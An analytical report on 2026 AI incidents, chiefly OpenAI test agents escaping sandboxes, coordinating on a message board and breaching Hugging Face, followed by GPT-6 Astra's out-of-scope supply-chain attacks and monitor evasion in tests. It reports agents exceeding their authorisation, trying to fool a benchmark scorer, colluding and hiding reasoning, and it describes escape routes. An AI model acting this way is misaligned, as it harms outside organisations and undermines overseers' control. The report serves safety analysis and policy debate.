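One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. It accounted for about 95% of the agents involved (an agent here is one copy of a model working on one task). The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof.

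To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

### From a benchmark to a break-in

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. They could install software through a shared service inside the company's network, and by the next day some had used it to reach the public internet. The agents also used the service to leave one another messages. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and passed them on. A day later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they went from a single process to administrative control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

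METR and Redwood Research sent three people to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

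Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when its AI-assisted monitoring flagged it, and the company had locked the agents out by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company did not know whose they were. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

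On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over part of its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the anomalous activity. According to the later timeline, the team made this discovery six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion.

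The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets for its website. They had also taken credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied parts of some private datasets to public pages. One agent altered private source code, though the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. The agents also misused an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and a customer's application hosted on the cloud provider Modal.

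Hugging Face then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but they refused because their guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used a model with public weights on its own machines. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

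### A check that did not exist

Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), said the agents had been looking for the benchmark's answers. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because nobody could break into the program through the specified flaw. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and according to Greenblatt (2026), they worked out within four hours how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI had not built it, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags.

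The evidence about the agents' motives is mixed. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. The investigators say that the two motives often overlapped and that they had no time to check the classification closely.

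OpenAI's figures support the link with impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Taking out the broken tasks would have removed much of the incentive to cheat, although an agent may also see a very hard task as impossible.

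Many agents recognized in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but no agent that alerted one.

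These findings have unusual limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading, and say they cannot rule out that it misled them. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information, though the investigators report that it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about the text. One reader of the online version objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

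### Two months of warnings

OpenAI had seen much of this behaviour before July, as its own report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, tried to get round network limits when they lacked a file, and began leaving each other notes | Its report mentions no response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the shared service | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
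| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during an ExploitGym test | An alert led responders to the test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the known holes |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
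| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not yet know |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The mistake of 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the responders had correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and a way into the network. On 5 July the responders found an even more serious compromise. But the incident response leaders did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, so OpenAI repaired the service without addressing the behaviour.

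The model had also learned the behaviour during training. OpenAI trained the research model during weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were available, and some agents earned rewards for getting round their limits. OpenAI later found that agents' probing of its infrastructure had increased over one of the training runs, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised sharing had risen sharply. Rebuilding the service could not undo that training, and the new agents were on the internet within a day.

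OpenAI had foreseen that an agent might try to reach forbidden parts of the network and had controls against this. It assumed that blocking direct access would be enough, although every agent shared a service that could reach outside. It also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately.

The second assumption matters more as tests get larger. Suppose one agent in 5,000 would escape on its own. A trial with 100 agents would have a 2% chance of at least one escape, and a trial with 10,000 would have an 86% chance. If the agents can exchange messages, the first to escape can tell the others how.

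OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Like its replays of the long-running model's failures, this is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident. A new rule addresses the error of 27 June more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Anthropic did when it applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

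Neither report mentions schedule pressure. Its absence from the report by Wijk and colleagues is only weak evidence that there was none, because their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI's report does not explain why the company restarted its tests two days after discovering the takeover, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices behind its response. The company may have been in a hurry to finish the tests, or it may have believed that the repair had worked. The breach is good evidence that a developer underestimated a risk, but it doesn't show that a release date was the reason.

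### Other tests that reached real systems

Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of some of its tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with live internet access (8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 14%). Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues note reports of message boards similar to OpenAI's among other companies' agents.

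If agents overstep their limits in 8% of runs, the institute's figure, a trial of 20 runs has about an 82% chance of including at least one case. People can watch 20 runs closely and stop them by hand. A developer can therefore find out that individual agents ignore their limits before it launches thousands, though large trials may still be necessary to show how hundreds of agents behave together.

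Anthropic reported on 31 August that, after its own incidents, it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training, and within weeks the heads of both companies were calling for slower development. Halting the evaluations removed the immediate hazard but also cut off evidence a developer needs to judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Such a halt is safest if the developer also holds back the model it can no longer test.

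### Planning and experience after the breach

People who favour planning can argue that the failure was predictable and that OpenAI should have contained it beforehand. METR had warned in January 2025 that an agent with an unintended goal could do harm before its release. Hugging Face recognised the attack as an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had long forecast. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats only the attacker's speed and autonomy as new, and its remedies are even older than the forecasts: isolate whatever runs code, limit what each credential can do, and watch the accounts that machines use. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to dismiss warnings about AI as depending on "magic", until companies met several of those conditions by ordinary means.

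Containment doesn't require engineers to guess why an agent might try to get out. A properly sealed network would have held these agents whether they were looking for answers, the scorer or something nobody had imagined. But sealing a network is hard, and these agents used flaws in the shared service that its maker had not known about. OpenAI now accepts that no single barrier is reliable and that several independent ones should have to fail before an agent can escape.

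Advocates of empirical work reply that a general forecast of escape would not have shown how the agents would behave together. Agents assigned tasks, recruited volunteers and adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. Some gave up their own chance of success so the others could learn about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot.

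The attack also gave evidence about the models' capability that tests on simulated networks had not, because a real company was defending the systems. Some safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

But OpenAI could have discovered its agents' cooperation without harming anyone. The agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and a team had seen some of this more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI failed at least twice to act on what it had seen. It could also have run a realistic test without involving outsiders. Its researchers had already simulated software tools so well that a model could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI could have observed how thousands of agents behave together in a sealed copy of part of the internet that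 included an invented company. This would have been expensive, and some agents might have spotted the imitation, but a failure would have stayed inside OpenAI.

The planners therefore have the better case about how OpenAI should have run the test. But the empirical case is stronger on what to test for, because few threat models written before May would have included an agent that sacrifices its own task to help other agents cheat.

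### Outsiders who never agreed to the test

A model that customers cannot use can still affect people outside the company, as the long-running model's GitHub posting had already shown. This "pre-deployment" test ran without the usual safeguards, so it exposed Hugging Face to a more dangerous configuration than OpenAI's customers faced. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would still have remained, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the rest used.

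Keeping such a test small does little to limit the damage, as with a pilot release in which one user can cause the whole harm. The developer therefore needs to decide whether to run the test as carefully as it would decide on a release, considering who could be hurt, what would stop the agents, and who has the authority to end the test. Delay is also less disruptive at this stage because no customer is waiting for a benchmark result, although a late result may hold up a launch.

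The people at risk are in a weaker position than customers, who can read the terms, stop using the product or choose another. Hugging Face could do none of these, and it did not learn who had attacked it until a week after it locked the agents out.

It is unclear how well the law protects such outsiders. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and says the case is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. If legal responsibility depends on intent, a developer that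 did not foresee where its agents would go is better protected than one that did, which discourages planning. Making developers pay for damage their tests cause, whatever they intended, would give them a reason to seal the network before testing.

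## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released in stages, one withheld

OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face breach when it had to decide what to do with Astra, a more capable model that had played no part in the breach. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. It began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September it announced that it was withholding the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

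### From doubt to release in 27 days

A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many important, well-defended systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

After a few days of testing in early August, OpenAI was unsure whether Astra met either condition. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet comply with stricter security rules. It also began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, even in training. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

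The breach had already slowed OpenAI down. On 18 August, the company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave few figures. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

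By 1 September OpenAI had reached a conclusion about Astra's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so the company made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

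OpenAI began the release two days later. It started with selected organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

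OpenAI could learn little from a limited release of a few days, but it had already learned from its own employees' use of the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block a version from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before most employees could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI then monitored customers' use with a system based on the one it had tried internally.

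### How a model at the highest level can go on sale

"Critical" describes what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards, so the label doesn't rule out a release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model, one level below Critical, before deploying it. For a Critical model, OpenAI must also meet that standard during development. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

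The people who want to sell the model therefore also decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. For Astra, they had to consider that an outsider might use the model to attack somebody, and that the model might attack somebody on its own while carrying out a harmless task.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests from outsiders more reliably. It refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts therefore have to stop much of what the model lets through. OpenAI expected these safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too, including defensive security.

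OpenAI guarded against misbehavior by the model itself by training it to respect limits and by using monitors that read its reasoning and can stop its actions. It tested the training with "honeypots", which offered the model a chance to break into nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI built these from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol took that chance in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

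### Attacks that nobody had requested

On 28 September, 25 days after the release began, the UK's AI Security Institute published a much less favourable result. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task without being asked, tampering with software that the targets relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

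| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypots: tried to break into surrounding systems | 56% | 0% |
| AI Security Institute's simulation: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: flags for more serious misbehaviour | Baseline | About half as many |

Astra looks far safer than Sol in OpenAI's tests but far more dangerous in the institute's. Skill may explain part of the difference, because the institute's figure counts completed attacks. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would have been almost exactly those the institute found. Astra may therefore not have been more willing to attack than Sol, although the harm to a customer whose software it had tampered with would be the same either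 way.

Astra may also have learned to avoid one kind of honeypot without learning the general rule. OpenAI had focused Astra's training on respecting security restrictions and modelled the honeypots on a failure it already knew about. On 9 September it revised the system card to explain how those tests related to Astra's training and to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

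The institute chose situations where an attack was possible, and customers get Astra with classifiers and a monitor that can halt it, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often the model attacks strangers in ordinary use. The result is more informative about tests that run without those protections, such as the one that led to the July breach.

On launch day, the system card already described independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also created fake identities in these tests. OpenAI evidently knew of this kind of behaviour and judged the remaining risk acceptable, though the dates alone could suggest that it released Astra in good faith and British testers then discovered the problem.

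Socket objects that OpenAI left the findings out of its launch announcement, which presented Astra as much better behaved than Sol. They are also missing from the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), though the company included other bad news there. Customers who read only the summaries would have seen the favourable comparison but not the independent results that contradicted it. The institute's report came too late to influence the first decision to use the model, both for these customers and for any official who relied on the same pages. Publishing the outside results prominently at launch would have taken OpenAI very little time.

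Astra had also become harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform in a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had not seen it evade them to the same extent without such instructions, and regarded better alignment as the main protection. But monitors are supposed to work when alignment fails, and a misaligned model may also hide its reasoning.

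### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed behind

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Reuters. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay within the scope and authorisation of its tasks and did not report its work to users well enough. OpenAI named no tests and gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether GPT-6 Astra had met the same standard.

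Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", by which OpenAI means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, likewise describes the problem as the model's increased persistence, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

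The trade-off arises because a fault and a deliberate restriction can look the same from inside a task. A "permission denied" message may mean that an administrator closed a folder on purpose or that somebody set it up wrongly. Suppose a model encounters 950 faults and 50 restrictions. A cautious version tries to get past 60% of the faults and 2% of the restrictions, or 570 faults and one restriction. A persistent version tries to get past 90% and 10%, or 855 faults and five restrictions. The persistent version does 50% more useful work but commits five times as many violations. Developers can avoid the trade-off only by teaching the model to tell faults from restrictions, or to ask when it can't.

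Poor reporting makes the violations worse, because someone who gives an agent a task lasting several hours may read only its final summary. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent forced open a folder, the user has no reason to check. OpenAI's long-running model at least explained what it was doing when it disguised an action from a security check.

OpenAI could therefore release the model it had rated Critical and withhold a later one without contradicting itself. It could reserve Astra's most dangerous cyber functions for selected testers and sell the rest. A tendency to overstep instructions is harder to isolate, because it can appear in any customer's task. The institute's results complicate this distinction, since GPT-6 Astra had also gone beyond its scope and OpenAI kept it on sale. The company may have found GPT-6.1 worse, or it may have raised its standard after the incidents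 of September. Publishing the same scores for both models would show which explanation is correct.

### How much the decision reveals about commercial pressure

OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where Sam Altman gave the keynote. A new flagship model would have been an obvious announcement for the event. The case is therefore good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism about release schedules, which is that a developer will always launch on time whatever its testers find.

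The sacrifice was modest, however. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, and on 22 September OpenAI had added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its system card, so customers had plenty of new products to buy. The safety decision may also have made commercial sense, because companies don't want to pay for an agent that exceeds its authority and gives a poor account of its work.

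OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and leading AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Another incident after a launch could have seriously harmed the company.

Suppose a company that puts safety first would withhold a model like this 90% of the time, and a company that gives way to commercial pressure whenever a lot of money is at stake would still withhold it 60% of the time, because it would lose little money by doing so. If OpenAI was equally likely to be either kind of company beforehand, its decision to withhold the model raises the probability that it puts safety first from 50% to 60%. Withholding a model when a rival was about to take OpenAI's customers would be much stronger evidence.

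It is also impossible to tell from one public refusal how many other models OpenAI should have withheld. In November California sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state proves these allegations, they will be stronger evidence about OpenAI's usual practice than one delayed release.

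### The September pause

OpenAI had already stopped training its most capable models for the second time in three months when it withheld GPT-6.1. In August it had described new network controls designed so that no single compromise would be enough to let agents reach the internet. But on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's largest training run restarted, a research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

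One of the new safeguards had failed, but another, a monitor, caught the agent. OpenAI then paused training and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. It had kept these systems connected to some services for purposes such as recording results and checking identities. The agents gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

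One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's exercise led to a repair that also protected other companies.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and this time cut it off from the internet altogether. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said the agents had found no route out that was trivial to exploit while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the agents didn't find in the time they had.

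The two pauses show how hard it is to decide when a pause should end. OpenAI ended the first once it had built the safeguards it thought necessary, and an agent bypassed one of them within weeks. Before ending the second, OpenAI attacked its own defences and fixed the weaknesses it found. This is a better test, but the company still chose the attackers and judged the results, and it did not announce the restart until three weeks after it happened.

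### Why a safety case is more than a list of passed tests

During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should track whether models recognise tests, with limits that block further progress. They should keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that scores well. They should also use versions of the model from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did.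 The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

A company that follows such a list may have many good test results and still not know whether together they show that its model is safe. Suppose Heron's makers want to train a successor that can use software tools, and three test results count as passes. Security experts tried for two weeks to break out of the sandbox and failed. A monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes by the current model. An engineer can stop the run within a minute.

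To make a safety case, Heron's makers would have to start with the claim they care about, such as that training will not damage anyone else's systems. They would then argue that agents are unlikely to escape and that, if one does, the monitor will detect it and an engineer will stop it in time. The test results are evidence for individual steps in this argument, and a reviewer can check whether each step follows.

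Two weeks of attacks by a few experts reveal little about whether the sandbox would withstand thousands of agents probing it for months. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning, so its 95% success rate may not apply to a successor whose reasoning reveals less, which is the change OpenAI found in Astra. The one-minute shutdown is useless if an alert comes at night when nobody is on duty. A reviewer looking at a list of three passed tests could easily miss these problems.

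*Safety cases for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, had already proposed that developers use such arguments to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Engineers in other industries have used safety cases for much longer, and AI developers' versions compare poorly with theirs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of frontier AI safety cases. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It concedes that it will be difficult to make its own as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, which it attributes to the unpredictable complexity that appears at each new level of capability.

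The difficulty is partly a lack of evidence. Aircraft engineers can often draw on years of records for parts that wear out in familiar ways, but a new model has no such record. Another difficulty is that OpenAI writes its own safety case and decides whether it is good enough, whereas a nuclear operator in Britain must satisfy an independent regulator. The outside assessors OpenAI appointed in November may help, although they lack a regulator's power to stop the work. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests.

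### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November OpenAI described a three-stage process of research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance. During research it stays in a sandbox without live internet access, and OpenAI must build up evidence of good behaviour throughout training. According to IT之家, the company accepts that this slows its releases.

OpenAI has also made research easier to stop. Its new system, Control Room, gives every research task an identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission before producing an answer. If staff or an automated monitor halts the task, the answers stop within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier models stop working until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* adds that any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

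The 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated system triggers the stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to check a severe alert, so an attack could continue for about an hour after it was first detected. Stopping the agents at Hugging Face within that time would have kept them from gaining administrative control, but more capable agents might be faster.

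OpenAI still practices iterative deployment after these changes. It expects to miss things, watches what its models do and uses its findings to decide on the next step. It now begins this process inside the company, where employees encounter faults before customers do. Its planning has changed more, since OpenAI must now justify a training run before continuing it, rather than waiting until the model is finished to ask whether it is safe.

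Moving the process earlier has drawbacks. Employees use a model differently from the public, so they won't reveal the kind of unforeseen uses that OpenAI learned about from GPT-3's customers. Outsiders also have less time to adapt.

Cutting training off from the internet also postpones a risk until the internal stage, when employees can connect the model to the live internet, possibly for the first time since its training began. The review before that stage must predict how the model will behave in conditions it has not met, and a mistake could again harm people outside the company. A developer that reviews its models carefully will lose time to any rival that does not. This is one reason OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on shared safety checks, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

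## Anthropic's delayed training run: competition and the cost of waiting

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI proposed shared safety checks, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next frontier model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text and code, would start in January instead of November. Amodei explained the delay in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he also asked Congress to limit how quickly companies may use new AI models to build better ones.

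He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it beyond six weeks if its safety and security work was not far enough along by January. Mathur reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters to make its models' weights harder to steal and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

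Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Customers lost little at first, because the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement.

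### How a waiting period would work

Anthropic's third measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

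The more AI speeds up research, the further a fixed wait sets a company back. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop a new model with the help of its current one. The new model would let it develop the next one faster, but it must continue at the old speed during the wait.

| Speed of research with the new model | Time to next model, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
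| 1.5 times as fast | 80 days | 85 days | 110 days |
| 10 times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 93 days |

Anthropic seems much closer to the first row. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. In the first row, the 14-day rule adds only a few days per model. In the second row, it doubles the time between models, but 25 days would still be very little time to study a new model before it helped build another. The longer wait Amodei wants from Congress would help far more in the situation he fears.

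Amodei had explained in September why he wanted to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI had sped up its own development since the summer, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

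The case for the delay is close to the argument for iterative deployment, since researchers learn from existing models, but here they stop to learn before building the next one. If other companies carry on, a six-week delay hardly changes when the industry reaches a dangerous level of capability, though it gave Anthropic time to secure its own model. In August, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described pacing as giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not as a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By that definition, nobody can judge the six weeks without knowing what Anthropic had to finish and whether it did.

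### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had already disclosed what appears to be the same delay in its share prospectus, published on 26 October. The company said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic also warned there that such delays could defer revenue and leave it behind competitors. It added that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

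Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list took up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so one warning among so many doesn't prove that managers expected to lose money.

They seem to have had reason to. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic had also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for regardless of sales. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a six-week delay to a new model cut sales by a tenth over that period, Anthropic would lose almost $800 million in revenue.

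Anthropic could afford the delay. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It raised another $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. But waiting risked letting its rivals get ahead. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to them unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow frontier development on its own. In the November essay, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised for any company.

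The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to automate most of its research but keep people in charge. Still, the prospectus described the delay to investors as a business risk, while the essay presented it to the public as a first step towards rules for everyone.

### Why it is hard to wait alone

Suppose two companies each have a model that needs more testing. The table gives the value of each outcome to the companies, with the first company's value first.

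| | Second company waits | Second company releases |
|---|---|---|
| First company waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First company releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

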